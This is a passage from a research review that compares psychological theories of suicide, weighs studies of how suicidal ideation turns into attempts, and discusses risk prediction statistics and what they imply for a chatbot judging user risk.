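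The interaction between pain and hopelessness does not seem to predict later suicidal desire. Pachkowski and colleagues surveyed 446 of the participants again after six months and found that pain and hopelessness each predicted desire, but their interaction did not. In a model that included both factors and the person's initial desire, only hopelessness remained significant. Tsai and colleagues also found no interaction when they predicted desire four weeks and three months ahead.

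Both teams reply that the theory describes what happens within hours or days, so a test months later shows how useful it is for prediction, not whether it is true. This is reasonable, and studies with frequent surveys give it some support. Wolford-Clevenger, Flores and Stuart collected 836 daily surveys from 38 people for *Proximal correlates of suicidal ideation among transgender and gender diverse people*. Pain was linked to ideation on the same day only when hopelessness was at least average. Lewis, Cain and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 high-risk adults six times a day for two weeks for *An Ecological Momentary Assessment Study of the Influence of Psychic Pain*. Hopelessness, loneliness and feeling like a burden were more strongly linked to ideation and planning when people were in more emotional pain.

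These samples are small, but *Psychache, Hopelessness, and Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors*, a survey of 11,399 Chinese students, also found a significant but small interaction between pain and hopelessness for ideation in the past year. So the first step is probably right that each strengthens the other's effect on ideation. None of the studies shows that both are necessary, and *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* found little research on the theory in adolescents.

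### Three kinds of capability

Joiner's account emphasizes acquired capability, which comes from habituation to pain and fear. Klonsky and May add dispositional and practical capability. Dispositional capability is largely genetic. For example, a person born with low sensitivity to pain has more of it, and a person with a phobia of blood has less. Practical capability is access to means and knowledge of them. It is the easiest kind for other people to reduce, because they cannot change a person's temperament or past.

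Klonsky and May wrote a six-item questionnaire with two items for each kind. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

| Study | Groups compared | Dispositional | Acquired | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klonsky and May | 127 with a past attempt, 246 with ideation only | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Dhingra and colleagues | 161 with a past attempt, 301 with ideation only | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
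| Tsai and colleagues | 108 with a past attempt, 82 without | not significant | not significant | 0.88 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 15 who attempted during follow-up, 87 who did not | not significant | not significant | 0.90 |

The American differences are small, as Klonsky and May acknowledge. For all three kinds of capability combined, d was 0.42, which means that about 62 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person with a past attempt would score higher than a randomly chosen person with ideation but no attempt. For practical capability in the British survey, the figure is about 73 percent.

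The British survey also contains some of the best evidence for the ideation-to-action framework. When Dhingra and colleagues held current suicidal desire constant, practical and acquired capability still distinguished students who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it. Pain, hopelessness, thwarted belongingness and burdensomeness did not. The framework predicts this pattern. But the survey was cross-sectional, so it can't rule out that people know more about means because they have made an attempt.

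Practical capability may also be less separate from the desire to die than the theory implies. In the American survey, it correlated at 0.34 with pain and 0.29 with ideation, while the other two kinds of capability correlated at 0.10 or lower with both. Perhaps people who want to die start looking for means, which would make practical capability partly a result of strong ideation. A chatbot user's question about means could then signal ideation as much as capability.

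### Following patients after hospital

Only a prospective study can begin to resolve this, and the main one is by Tsai and colleagues. They recruited 190 adults admitted to psychiatric units at a hospital in British Columbia, whether or not they had ever been suicidal. More than half had attempted suicide before, and 62 percent had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. The patients answered the same questionnaires in hospital, four weeks later and about three months after discharge. Of the 102 patients with complete data, 15 attempted suicide during the study, 13 of whom had attempted it before.

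Patients who went on to make an attempt had reported much higher practical capability in hospital. This difference remained significant after adjusting for whether they had ever had suicidal ideation, but not after adjusting for how strongly they wanted to die at the time (p = 0.074). The second adjustment is the better test of the third step, in which capability determines whether strong desire leads to an attempt. The odds ratio fell only from 1.22 to 1.18, so the study may have had too few attempts to detect a real effect.

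Acquired and dispositional capability did not predict attempts. Tsai and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, meaning that most patients already had so much capability that their scores could hardly differ. The total scores show little sign of this. They averaged 20.7 out of 36, close to the 20.3 in the American online survey, and varied more. Perhaps these two kinds of capability matter less than the theory holds, or two questions are too few to measure each one.

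Pain correlated more strongly with attempts during the study (0.35) than the total capability score did (0.18). The theory allows for some link between pain and attempts, since pain makes ideation stronger, but it does not suggest that pain should predict who makes an attempt better than capability does.

The study recorded only two first attempts, so it provides almost no evidence about the transition from ideation to attempt. Those two patients were 5 percent of the 41 who had never attempted suicide before, but with such small numbers the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. Some of the 41 may never have had suicidal ideation either. No analysis could show how the two patients differed from the rest, and practical capability could be important for first attempts or irrelevant to them.

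The study is more informative about repeated attempts. Among the 61 patients with a past attempt, the 13 who made another had higher practical capability than the 48 who didn't (d = 0.75). This difference could be useful in a hospital, where many patients have attempted suicide before. But it may not apply to people who have only thought about suicide, particularly if the questionnaire partly measures knowledge gained in an earlier attempt.

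Dropout is a further problem. The paper describes 68 people who dropped out, 10 of whom had returned to hospital after a suicide attempt. Counting those 10 would have raised the number of attempts from 15 to 25. Most of the dropouts said they feared being hospitalized or treated against their will, so the study may have lost some of the patients who were most important to follow.

Research on first attempts raises a harder question for the third step. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lambert and colleagues in which psychological pain predicted first attempts over ten weeks better than depression, hopelessness or the severity of ideation did. If pain leads to an attempt only by making ideation stronger, the severity of ideation should predict attempts better than pain does. One possible reply is that ideation changes quickly, so a single measurement soon goes out of date, while pain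 may last longer and predict who will become suicidal again.

### The wider evidence on capability

In *Suicide capability within the ideation-to-action framework*, Bayliss, Christensen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 90 studies of adults, most of them cross-sectional. Fifty-five were about acquired capability, 13 about dispositional capability and 8 about practical capability, which has had the most promising results but the least attention. Of ten others that fitted none of these kinds, seven concerned mental functions such as planning and self-control, which were often impaired in people who had attempted suicide, and three concerned neurological responses to stress. Bayliss and colleagues propose these functions and responses as a fourth contributor to capability.

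Seven studies in the review compared the painful and frightening experiences of people who had attempted suicide with those of other people, and all seven found a difference. Fear of death often failed to distinguish the groups. This is a problem for the theory, which holds that such experiences create capability by reducing fear. Childhood abuse can also leave a person in lasting emotional pain, so its link with attempts may have little to do with capability. None of the seven studies measured capability itself, so they can't show whether it explains the link.

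*The relevance of the interpersonal theory of suicide*, a study of autistic adults, found a link between lower fear and past suicide attempts but could not establish which came first.

Four of the 90 studies measured all three kinds of capability. One was the British survey and another was a case study of a single person. In the third, a survey of 1,097 Chinese students, total capability distinguished those who had attempted suicide from those with ideation, but acquired and dispositional capability did not do so separately. Only about 4 percent of the sample, roughly 42 people, had made an attempt. The fourth, an Iranian survey, reported both that acquired capability had a significant effect on attempts and that it had none. The case for combining the three kinds therefore rests mostly on two student surveys. Most earlier questionnaires covered a single aspect of capability, so the 16-item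 scale with four subscales in Rogers's *Development and validation of a multidimensional capability for suicide scale* may help.

A later Iranian study, *Structural Equation Modeling of Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (Mohammadi, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024), found that capability did not predict suicidal behavior, but it is a weak test. It surveyed 260 students after excluding 110 people who had attempted suicide, whom a test of the third step needs to include. It measured only acquired capability, and its outcome was a questionnaire score that mixes past behavior with recent ideation, threats and the person's own estimate of a future attempt.

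Capability also varies over short periods, which a single questionnaire can't show. For *Fluidity in capability*, Bayliss, Hughes and colleagues (2023) sent 75 Australian adults with a history of ideation or attempts four short surveys a day for two weeks. Acquired and dispositional capability were fairly stable, while practical capability varied more. The review *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors* reports that change within individuals accounted for 45 percent of the variation in practical capability in this study and 31 percent of the variation in acquired capability.

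None of the three kinds distinguished the nine participants who had attempted suicide in the past year from the others. Only suicidal mental imagery did, in which people pictured themselves preparing to harm themselves or make an attempt. Nobody made an attempt during the two weeks, so the study can't show whether such imagery precedes an attempt. Mental imagery is not among the three-step theory's four factors, but O'Connor's model includes it as a volitional moderator.

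## How does the integrated motivational-volitional model explain suicide attempts, and how has it fared in tests?

The integrated motivational-volitional model has many more parts than the other two theories. Rory O'Connor proposed it in 2011, and O'Connor and Kirtley (2018) set out a fuller version in *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour*. They borrowed its division from the theory of planned behavior, a general psychological theory that separates forming an intention from acting on it. "Motivational" refers to how a person comes to want to die, and "volitional" to how they come to act.

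### From defeat to ideation

The model has three phases. In the first, the pre-motivational phase, a person's biology, circumstances and life events make them more vulnerable. One such vulnerability is socially prescribed perfectionism, the belief that the important people in one's life expect far too much. Someone who believes this is more likely to feel defeated when a relationship goes wrong. O'Connor and Kirtley hold that all background factors, including poverty and childhood adversity, affect suicide only through the two later phases.

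The motivational phase runs from defeat to entrapment to suicidal ideation. Defeat is the sense of having failed or been beaten, often after a rejection or a loss, and humiliation can play the same role. Entrapment is the sense of being unable to escape. The model takes this pairing from evolutionary psychology, where "arrested flight" describes the state of someone who has lost a struggle and can't get away. Suicide can come to look like the only way out to a person in this state.

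Entrapment can be external or internal. People with external entrapment want to get away from something in their lives, and might agree with the statement "I am in a relationship I cannot get out of". People with internal entrapment want to get away from their own minds, and might agree with "I would like to escape from my thoughts and feelings". Both statements come from the questionnaire that Höller, Kremers and colleagues used in *Trapped in my inner prison* (2022). Hopelessness, by contrast, is a general pessimism about the future. A soldier counting the days to the end of a bad posting may feel trapped without feeling hopeless.

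A moderator is a factor that makes a step in the model more or less likely. Poor problem-solving, brooding and a biased memory of one's own past, which O'Connor and Kirtley call threat-to-self moderators, make defeat more likely to lead to entrapment. Motivational moderators affect whether entrapment leads to ideation. They include social support, goals, reasons for living, the ability to imagine a good future, and Joiner's two states, belongingness and burdensomeness.

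Suppose a man named Martin takes over the family restaurant and it goes bankrupt. He feels defeated. Another person might negotiate with the creditors and look for work, but Martin broods on the failure until he feels trapped by his debts and shame. He might still not think about suicide if he could picture a decent year ahead or felt close to his sister. But he has stopped answering her calls and believes he only brings her trouble. He begins to think about suicide.

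### What turns ideation into an attempt

Whether Martin goes from thinking about suicide to attempting it depends on the volitional moderators. O'Connor and Kirtley accept Joiner's two components of capability but think other factors matter too.

| Volitional moderator | What it means | How it might lead to an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Access to means | A means of suicide is within reach | An attempt takes less effort |
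| Planning | The person has a detailed plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that" | A situation can set off the act |
| Exposure to others' suicidal behavior | A relative or friend has harmed themselves or attempted suicide | The person may imitate them, or think of suicide more readily under stress |
| Impulsivity | The person tends to act without thinking | The thought has less time to pass |
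| Fearlessness about death | Dying frightens the person less than it does most people | Fear no longer holds them back |
| Pain tolerance | The person can bear more physical pain than most | Pain no longer holds them back |
| Mental imagery | The person pictures themselves dying or dead | The images work as a rehearsal |
| Past behavior | The person has harmed themselves or attempted suicide before | Each episode may shorten the path from distress to action |

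These factors are very different, and some may be signs of danger more than causes of it. A detailed plan, for example, may simply reflect strong ideation.

O'Connor and Kirtley also allow that people who feel in complete control of their suicidal behavior may go straight to an attempt without first forming an intention. This exception could account for the eight young people in Dresden who had made an attempt but reported no ideation or plan, but it also makes the model harder to refute.

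Based on the model, O'Connor and Kirtley advise matching help to the person's phase. Someone who feels trapped but isn't suicidal needs help with whatever is trapping them. Someone who is actively suicidal also needs something that makes acting on the thoughts less likely, such as a safety plan or a "volitional helpsheet", on which people decide in advance what they will do if suicidal thoughts come. In 2018, O'Connor and Kirtley knew of no evidence-based treatment for entrapment, which made the first half of this advice hard to follow.

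### How well the path to ideation holds up

*A systematic review of the studies testing the integrated motivational-volitional model* (Souza, Sosu and colleagues, 2024) included 100 studies with 138,365 participants. Only two covered all three phases, and neither tested the whole path in a single analysis. No study tested humiliation as a step on the path.

The cross-sectional evidence for the motivational phase is good. People who felt more defeated consistently felt more trapped, and 18 of 23 studies linked overall entrapment to ideation. The evidence that defeat comes before entrapment is much less clear. In one study, defeat predicted entrapment two and a half months later. In another, which surveyed people repeatedly for a week, defeat did not predict later entrapment once the researchers controlled for earlier entrapment. In a third, defeat and entrapment each predicted the other three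 hours later, but not after six hours or more. If the two states intensify each other within hours, the model's one-way path from defeat to entrapment is too simple.

Results for later ideation are also mixed. Two studies found that defeat led to ideation through entrapment over one and four months, but one of them no longer found this at six months. O'Connor and Kirtley cite a twelve-month study in which defeat predicted ideation and entrapment did not. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* describes a study of 74 adolescents in which a combined measure of defeat and entrapment predicted later ideation, but not after the researchers controlled for depression.

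Several studies that measured both internal and external entrapment found that only internal entrapment was associated with ideation, perhaps because a person can leave a job more easily than escape their own thoughts. Höller and colleagues suspected that internal entrapment is worse because it makes people more hopeless. In their online survey of 454 German-speaking adults, internal entrapment correlated with ideation at 0.63 and external entrapment at 0.56. Taking hopelessness into account reduced the association with ideation by about 64 percent for internal entrapment and 76 percent for external entrapment. The results did not support their explanation, since hopelessness accounted for less of the association for internal entrapment.

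Hopelessness correlated with ideation at 0.72, more strongly than either kind of entrapment did. This fits poorly with a model that leaves hopelessness out of its central path. It suggests that people may feel suicidal mostly when they expect to stay trapped, which is close to what Klonsky and May propose.

The evidence for the moderators in this phase is uneven. Brooding or other rumination strengthened the link between defeat and entrapment in three of six studies. Resilience weakened the link between entrapment and ideation in all four studies that tested it, and burdensomeness usually strengthened that link. Researchers have tested most of the other moderators only once or twice.

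### Two Danish studies

In *Testing the integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour among Danish adolescents*, Christiansen, Konieczna and colleagues (2026), including O'Connor, tested the model on 203 psychiatric outpatients aged 13 to 19. Sixty-one had never seriously considered or attempted suicide, 74 had considered it but not attempted it, and 68 had attempted it at least once.

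The team used path analysis, which estimates how strongly each step in a proposed chain is connected to the next. The coefficient from defeat to entrapment was 0.88, so patients one standard deviation above average in defeat tended to be 0.88 standard deviations above average in entrapment. The coefficient from entrapment to ideation was 0.44, the lowest in the chain. Multiplying the two gives about 0.39, the part of the association between defeat and ideation that runs through entrapment. The weakest link is also the most important one in the model, since O'Connor and Kirtley describe entrapment as the bridge between defeat and ideation.

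The strongest link, between defeat and entrapment, may be less impressive than it looks. When the same team asked the same questions about both in a school survey, the coefficient was 0.86. Given the reliability figures in that survey, random error would have kept the two measures from correlating much above 0.89 even if they had measured exactly the same thing. Perhaps teenagers don't distinguish between feeling defeated and feeling trapped, or the questions fail to separate the two. A study of Chinese adolescents cited by Christiansen and colleagues found a coefficient of only 0.13 for this step, so the result must depend heavily on the population or the questionnaire.

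For the volitional phase, the team measured exposure to others' suicidal behavior, impulsivity, fearlessness about death, pain tolerance, mental imagery and repeated self-injury without intent to die. They left out planning and access to means. For each patient, they counted how many of the six factors were present or above a cutoff.

Each added moderator multiplied the odds of having had only ideation by 2.21 and the odds of having made an attempt by 3.94, both relative to patients who had neither. The odds ratio for the transition from ideation to attempt, which compares attempters with patients who had only ideation, is 3.94 divided by 2.21, or about 1.8. If 30 in 100 suicidal patients with two moderators had made an attempt, about 43 in 100 with three moderators would have, and about 58 in 100 with four.

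That substantial difference remained after the team removed self-injury from the count. But when they analyzed the moderators together, only fearlessness about death and repeated self-injury were still independently associated with attempts. Self-injury had by far the largest odds ratios in the separate analyses, 38 for attempts and 5.4 for ideation. The moderators were also clearly associated with ideation, although in the model they play no part in causing it. Tests of capability in Joiner's theory had the same problem.

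A cross-sectional study of lifetime attempts can't show that the moderators came before the attempts. Most of the moderators described the patients at the time of the survey, so if a girl of 17 attempted suicide at 14, the analysis treats her fearlessness at 17 as a possible explanation for the earlier attempt. Tests of capability have the same problem, but here it extends to the other moderators. She may have met other young people who harm themselves in treatment after the attempt, and she may still picture what happened. Some of the imagery questions asked about past self-harm.

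The path analysis has the same weakness. The model fitted the patients' answers almost perfectly, but that is little evidence of causal direction, because a simple chain from defeat to an attempt implies the same correlations as one from an attempt to defeat.

Christiansen, Konieczna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,581 students aged 13 to 19 in 11 schools for *Testing the Integrated Motivational-Volitional Model of suicidal behavior*. Thirty percent had seriously considered suicide and 7.7 percent had attempted it. The model's central path from defeat through entrapment to ideation appeared again, but defeat was also directly associated with ideation, so entrapment explained only part of the link between them.

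The school survey also tested whether the volitional moderators changed the strength of the link between ideation and behavior, as moderators should by definition. Mental imagery strengthened the link with self-harm, which included injury without intent to die. None of the five moderators tested significantly strengthened the link with suicide attempts. The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that all five acted as moderators in all the models.

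Still, the school survey is weak evidence against the moderators. It included only about 120 students who had made an attempt, too few to detect a modest interaction. The test was also demanding because, as in tests of Joiner's theory, factors that only multiply the odds of an attempt don't count as interacting.

### Do the moderators predict later attempts?

Souza and colleagues compared people who had acted on their thoughts with people who had only had them. They counted self-harm of any intent as acting, so the table is only partly about suicide attempts.

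| Moderator | Studies at one point in time | Studies that followed people |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | higher in all five | higher in one of three |
| Exposure to others' suicidal behavior | higher in four of five | no difference |
| Acquired capability | higher in two of three | did not strengthen the link between ideation and attempts in the one test |
| Mental imagery | higher in the only one | none reported |
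| Past suicidal behavior or self-harm | mixed results in two | predicted attempts in both |

Except for past behavior, the model's factors mostly lose their support when researchers measure them before the attempt. In *What distinguishes adolescents with suicidal thoughts from those who have attempted suicide?*, a study of 4,772 members of a birth cohort, exposure to other people's self-harm was among the clearest differences between attempters and adolescents who had only thought about suicide. But *Predictors of future suicide attempt among adolescents with suicidal thoughts*, which followed some of the same cohort, found only weak evidence that exposure predicted an attempt among those who had thought about suicide, and none among those who had harmed themselves without suicidal intent. Neither impulsivity nor having a suicide plan predicted attempts.

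*Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, which also covers the follow-up, reports that self-injury, use of cannabis and other drugs, and a personality trait called intellect or openness did predict attempts among adolescents with suicidal thoughts. Of these, only self-injury is on O'Connor's list.

The finding about plans matters for a chatbot because asking whether a user has a plan is an obvious way to judge how serious the danger is. A plan might still be an important warning over the next few hours or days. The cohort study covered a much longer period, in which a person can make and drop a plan many times.

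More generally, the review *Understanding the emergence of suicidal thoughts and behaviors in adolescence* concludes that the literature doesn't broadly support impulsivity as the factor that turns ideation into an attempt. A general tendency to act without thinking may be the wrong thing to measure. Some research in adults instead links the transition to losing control specifically when in a bad mood, but few studies have followed this tendency over time.

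In *Exploring risk and protective factors which distinguish suicidal and self-harm behaviours*, Etherson, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 studies that compared suicide attempts with ideation in people aged about 13 to 25. The findings were inconsistent, but self-injury, abuse, violence and family conflict tended to distinguish attempters, while closeness to parents and good school results seemed protective. Exposure and impulsivity distinguished people who had harmed themselves from those who had only thought about it, although just seven studies made that comparison. These two moderators from O'Connor's model may therefore explain self-harm better than they explain suicide attempts.

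One of the model's better prospective results concerns entrapment, which is supposed to explain ideation. O'Connor and Kirtley describe a four-year study in which entrapment and past attempts were the only independent predictors of a return to hospital for self-harm, after controlling for depression and hopelessness. Souza and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study, report that ideation stopped predicting self-harm once the analysis included other factors. These results are useful for anyone looking for warning signs, but they raise the same problem for the model as the study of pain and first attempts did for the three-step theory, since ideation should predict self-harm better than entrapment does. One possible explanation is that entrapment, like pain, lasts longer than ideation.

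### The three theories side by side

The three theories differ over where the wish to die comes from and how many things can turn it into an attempt.

| | Interpersonal theory | Three-step theory | Integrated motivational-volitional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of ideation | thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness | pain with hopelessness | defeat that leads to entrapment |
| Role of hopelessness | makes the desire active if it concerns belonging and being a burden | necessary for any ideation | separate from entrapment and outside the central path |
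| Role of other people | their absence causes ideation | connectedness keeps existing ideation from growing | support and belonging make it less likely that entrapment leads to ideation |
| What turns ideation into an attempt | less fear of death and more tolerance of pain | acquired, dispositional and practical capability | capability, access to means, planning, exposure, impulsivity, imagery and past behavior |

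The three theories would often describe the same person in different words. Martin, for example, feels like a burden, is in pain without hope, and is trapped. The theories make different predictions only about people who have some of these states but not others.

Joiner's interpersonal theory and O'Connor's model differ about a woman who believes she is a burden but doesn't feel trapped. In Joiner's theory, an extreme form of that belief is enough for passive ideation, whereas in O'Connor's model, burdensomeness matters mainly because it makes a trapped person more likely to think of suicide. The Danish school survey has some evidence on this. Burdensomeness strengthened the link between entrapment and ideation, as O'Connor's model predicts, but it made the most difference among students who felt least trapped. That looks more like Joiner's theory, in which burdensomeness can cause ideation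 by itself.

O'Connor's model and the three-step theory make different predictions about the soldier waiting for the end of a bad posting. Klonsky and May would expect no ideation, because he has hope. In O'Connor's model, hope makes ideation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Few studies have looked for people who feel trapped but hopeful, and they may be hard to find in large numbers, since correlations between entrapment and hopelessness were about 0.7 in the survey by Höller and colleagues.

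The theories also disagree about whether someone who still fears death could attempt suicide on impulse. In the interpersonal theory, a serious attempt requires a reduced fear of death. The three-step theory allows for other sources of capability, such as easy access to means. In O'Connor's model, impulsivity or exposure could be enough even if the fear remains. Fearlessness about death has had weak results in prospective studies, which favors the two broader theories, but only slightly, because most of the factors O'Connor added have also done poorly.

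Reviews that compare the theories also find stronger support for their explanations of suicidal thoughts than for their explanations of action. Torino, Calati and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation-to-action framework of suicide*, reviewed 65 studies, of which 51 tested O'Connor's model, 12 tested the three-step theory and two tested both. They found robust support for both theories' accounts of how ideation forms, but conflicting results on the transition from ideation to action. They attribute the conflict mainly to the practical and ethical difficulties of studying suicide. Those difficulties are real, but the results would also conflict if the theories had identified the wrong factors.

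*Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* covers all three theories in 73 studies of young people, 51 of them on the interpersonal theory. It found mixed evidence for each theory and no complete test of O'Connor's model in adolescents. Exposure to self-harm in the family most consistently distinguished those who had acted on suicidal thoughts from those who had only had them, though mostly in cross-sectional studies. None of these reviews gives a good reason to prefer one theory's account of the transition from thoughts to attempts, since researchers have rarely measured the competing factors in the same people and then followed them to see who attempted suicide.

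One recent study, *From hopeless thoughts to suicidal attempt* (Morillo-Sarto, Ene-Gimeno and colleagues, 2026), does claim to favor O'Connor's model. It asked 918 Spanish students aged 14 to 21 whether, in the past year, they had felt that life was not worth living, wished to be dead, thought of taking their lives, made a plan or attempted suicide. The statistical model contained two main routes from distress to an attempt. The longer one passed through all the stages, including active thoughts and a plan. The shorter one went from feeling that life was not worth living to wishing to be dead, and then directly to an attempt. The two routes were about equally strong, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.21.

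Morillo-Sarto and colleagues argue that the short route counts against the interpersonal theory, which treats a passive wish to be dead as less dangerous. They also found that distress was associated with wishing to be dead even without the feeling that life was not worth living, which they take as evidence against the three-step theory's requirement of both pain and hopelessness. They think O'Connor's model explains the results better because it includes planning, which fits the long route, and impulsivity, which could explain the short one.

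The study can't support that much, because it was cross-sectional and didn't measure entrapment, burdensomeness, connectedness, capability or impulsivity. It measured hopeless thoughts as the feeling that life is not worth living, which is close to passive ideation and a poor indicator of whether the person expects things to improve. As in the Dresden sample, some students may also have had active thoughts too brief to be reported. O'Connor's model could fit the long route, the short one or both, so finding both is weak evidence for it.

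## How accurately, and how far ahead, can an attempt be forecast?

Most of the factors that the three theories use to explain suicide attempts have predicted them poorly, as has nearly everything else researchers have tried. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 prospective studies from fifty years of research. The risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. No category of risk factor did much better, and newer studies were no more accurate than older ones.

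This result counts heavily against treating any single factor as a reliable warning, but it doesn't show that the theories are wrong. The average study lasted nearly ten years, while a state such as feeling like a burden can change within a day. Researchers also rarely tested risk factors in combination, and five broad categories of factors made up nearly 80 percent of the tests. Franklin and colleagues concluded that such uniform research had not come close to testing most theories of suicide.

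Clinicians often use scales that add up several risk factors. In a 2017 meta-analysis led by the Australian psychiatrist Gregory Carter, such scales had a pooled positive predictive value of 5.5 percent for suicide and about 26 percent for self-harm. These figures came from patients, among whom both outcomes are probably much more common than among chatbot users.

### How much the severity of ideation adds

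The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale is one of the most widely used tools for assessing suicide risk. It rates the severity of ideation from 1, a wish to be dead, to 5, an intention to act on a specific plan. A separate intensity score covers how often the thoughts occur, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what deters the person from acting, and the reasons for the thoughts. The scale also records past suicidal behavior.

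The first meta-analysis of how well the scale predicts attempts came out in 2025 and pooled 27 prospective studies.

| What the scale recorded at the start | Odds ratio for a later attempt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A past suicide attempt | 2.78 | 1.82 to 4.24 |
| Any suicidal ideation | 3.20 | 1.27 to 8.06 |
| Severity of ideation, per point | 1.46 | 1.29 to 1.65 |
| Intensity of ideation, per point | 1.11 | 1.04 to 1.18 |

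The odds of a later suicide attempt are about 4.5 times as high at the highest severity level as at the lowest, four steps below. If 5 in 100 people at the lowest level later attempted suicide, about 19 in 100 at the highest level would. The odds ratio for intensity is much smaller, but it can't be compared directly with the one for severity because the intensity score has far more points. Even a wish to be dead, the mildest level, predicted attempts, so a chatbot that responded only to active thoughts would miss a sign of risk.

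These results need some caution because the studies of past attempts varied widely and showed signs of publication bias, which can make an association look stronger than it is. Four of the meta-analysis's authors receive royalties from commercial use of the scale. The meta-analysis omits sensitivity and specificity because the studies had such different follow-up periods. It therefore shows that higher scores go with more attempts, but not how many of the people above a given score would make one.

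The Swedish study *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* followed adults who had recently harmed themselves, and one fifth of them attempted suicide within six months. The scale's total score and intensity score distinguished those patients from the rest only somewhat better than chance. The severity score did not predict attempts once the researchers accounted for age, sex and past attempts, perhaps because nearly all the patients had high severity scores at the start.

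Even if severity predicts attempts poorly among people who are all highly suicidal, a specific feature of their suicidal thoughts might predict them better. Rogers, Bozzay and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Examining the predictive utility of suicidal ideation characteristics* with 249 adults who had just left a psychiatric hospital in the United States. Of the 226 who came back for an interview three weeks later, 34 had attempted suicide. In hospital, the patients had rated how frequent, long and intense their suicidal thoughts were, and whether they could stop them. Only the rating of whether they could stop the thoughts predicted attempts. Each point toward less control, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of an attempt by 1.8 (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.9).

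Over the following months, the association reversed, and patients who had reported less control made fewer attempts (odds ratio 0.68, adjusted for past attempts). Rogers and colleagues suggest the reversal may be a statistical artifact. That is plausible, but the three-week result, which rests on fewer attempts, could also be an artifact.

Other studies identified different features. In the Swedish sample, frequency, duration and deterrents predicted attempts. *Features of suicidal ideation that predict subsequent suicide attempt* (Batterham, Werner-Seidler and colleagues, 2026) compared five features: frequency, control, distress, interference with daily life and how close the person had come to an attempt. The study covered three Australian groups, made up of 836 adults from the general population, 916 school pupils and 103 psychological outpatients. Each feature predicted attempts over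 the next six to twelve months when tested alone, but none did so consistently when all five were tested together. The total score predicted attempts in much the same way across the three groups.

This is probably because the five features overlap. Someone whose thoughts are frequent usually also finds them distressing and hard to control, so each answer is a rough measure of the same severity, and adding the answers up cancels some of the error. For a chatbot, this suggests that a general estimate of how severe the thoughts are is more useful than the answer to any single question.

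### Why a fairly good test still flags mostly the wrong people

Even an accurate test has trouble with a rare outcome. If p is the share of people who will attempt suicide in the period, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose one million people with suicidal ideation take a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, and that 1 percent of them attempt suicide within three months and 0.1 percent within a particular week. These values are illustrative.

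| | Three months | One week |
|---|---|---|
| People who attempt suicide | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, and attempt suicide | 8,000 | 800 |
| Flagged, but do not | 198,000 | 199,800 |
| Total flagged | 206,000 | 200,600 |
| Missed | 2,000 | 200 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 0.4% |

The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attempt by four (80 percent divided by 20 percent) whatever the period. But the risk over the next few days is so small that it remains small after this increase, so flags are wrong most often for the period when a forecast would help most. For half of the one-week flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.92 percent. In the first section's example, 41 percent of flags were right only because the example covered a whole year and assumed a more specific test.

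A test's predictive value depends on the group as much as on the period. Of the patients Rogers and colleagues followed, 15 percent attempted suicide within three weeks of leaving hospital, so the 80 percent test would have a positive predictive value of about 41 percent for them. If a user mentions leaving hospital last week after a suicidal crisis, that fact may therefore be more useful to a chatbot for judging short-term risk than any of the theories' constructs.

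Whether 3.9 percent is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the chatbot only asks them plainly about suicide, asking 206,000 people to reach 8,000 seems reasonable. If it alerts emergency services, it does so for 198,000 people who were not going to make an attempt in that period, and some of them may never confide in anyone again.

### The case against risk scores

The 2022 self-harm guideline from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells health staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk to make such predictions. This is partly because the scales are inaccurate and partly because a low score can keep someone from getting the help they need. NICE wants staff to ask instead what the person needs and how to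 keep them safe.

A common explanation for the scales' inaccuracy is that they are crude. Franklin and colleagues called for machine learning, which can combine many risk factors in ways that a simple sum can't. An early model seemed very accurate. In *Risk factors for the transition from suicide ideation*, Nock, Millner and colleagues (2018) modeled which US soldiers with ideation had gone on to a first attempt. The model's area under the curve was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the 5 percent of soldiers with the highest scores accounted for 66 percent of the attempts.

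But that study was retrospective, so soldiers described their earlier thoughts after they knew whether they had made an attempt. One of its predictors was failing to answer questions about those thoughts. In a prospective Army study, in which 65 soldiers went on to make an attempt, the predictions had an area under the curve of 0.78. The tenth of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for 39 percent of later attempts.

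That is clearly better than most single risk factors, and it means the top tenth had about four times the average risk. If the average risk were 1 percent over three months, 3.9 percent of the people in the top tenth would make an attempt. The positive predictive value would be the same as for the illustrative test, but the model would identify only half as many of the people who would make an attempt.

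Richer models improve on scales, but NICE's second objection still applies to them. In the prospective study, the nine-tenths of soldiers with lower scores made 61 percent of the attempts, and a service that helped only the top tenth would have turned those soldiers away. The model also used soldiers' ranks and screening for mental disorders, and a chatbot usually has no comparable information about its users.

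### Comparing people and following one person

Some people talk to a chatbot every day, which gives it one advantage over a questionnaire given once a year. The closest research method is ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer short surveys on their phones, often several times a day. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 such studies of suicidal thoughts. More people reported ideation in these surveys than in ordinary questionnaires about the past, and the review found no evidence that the repeated questions systematically worsened mood or ideation.

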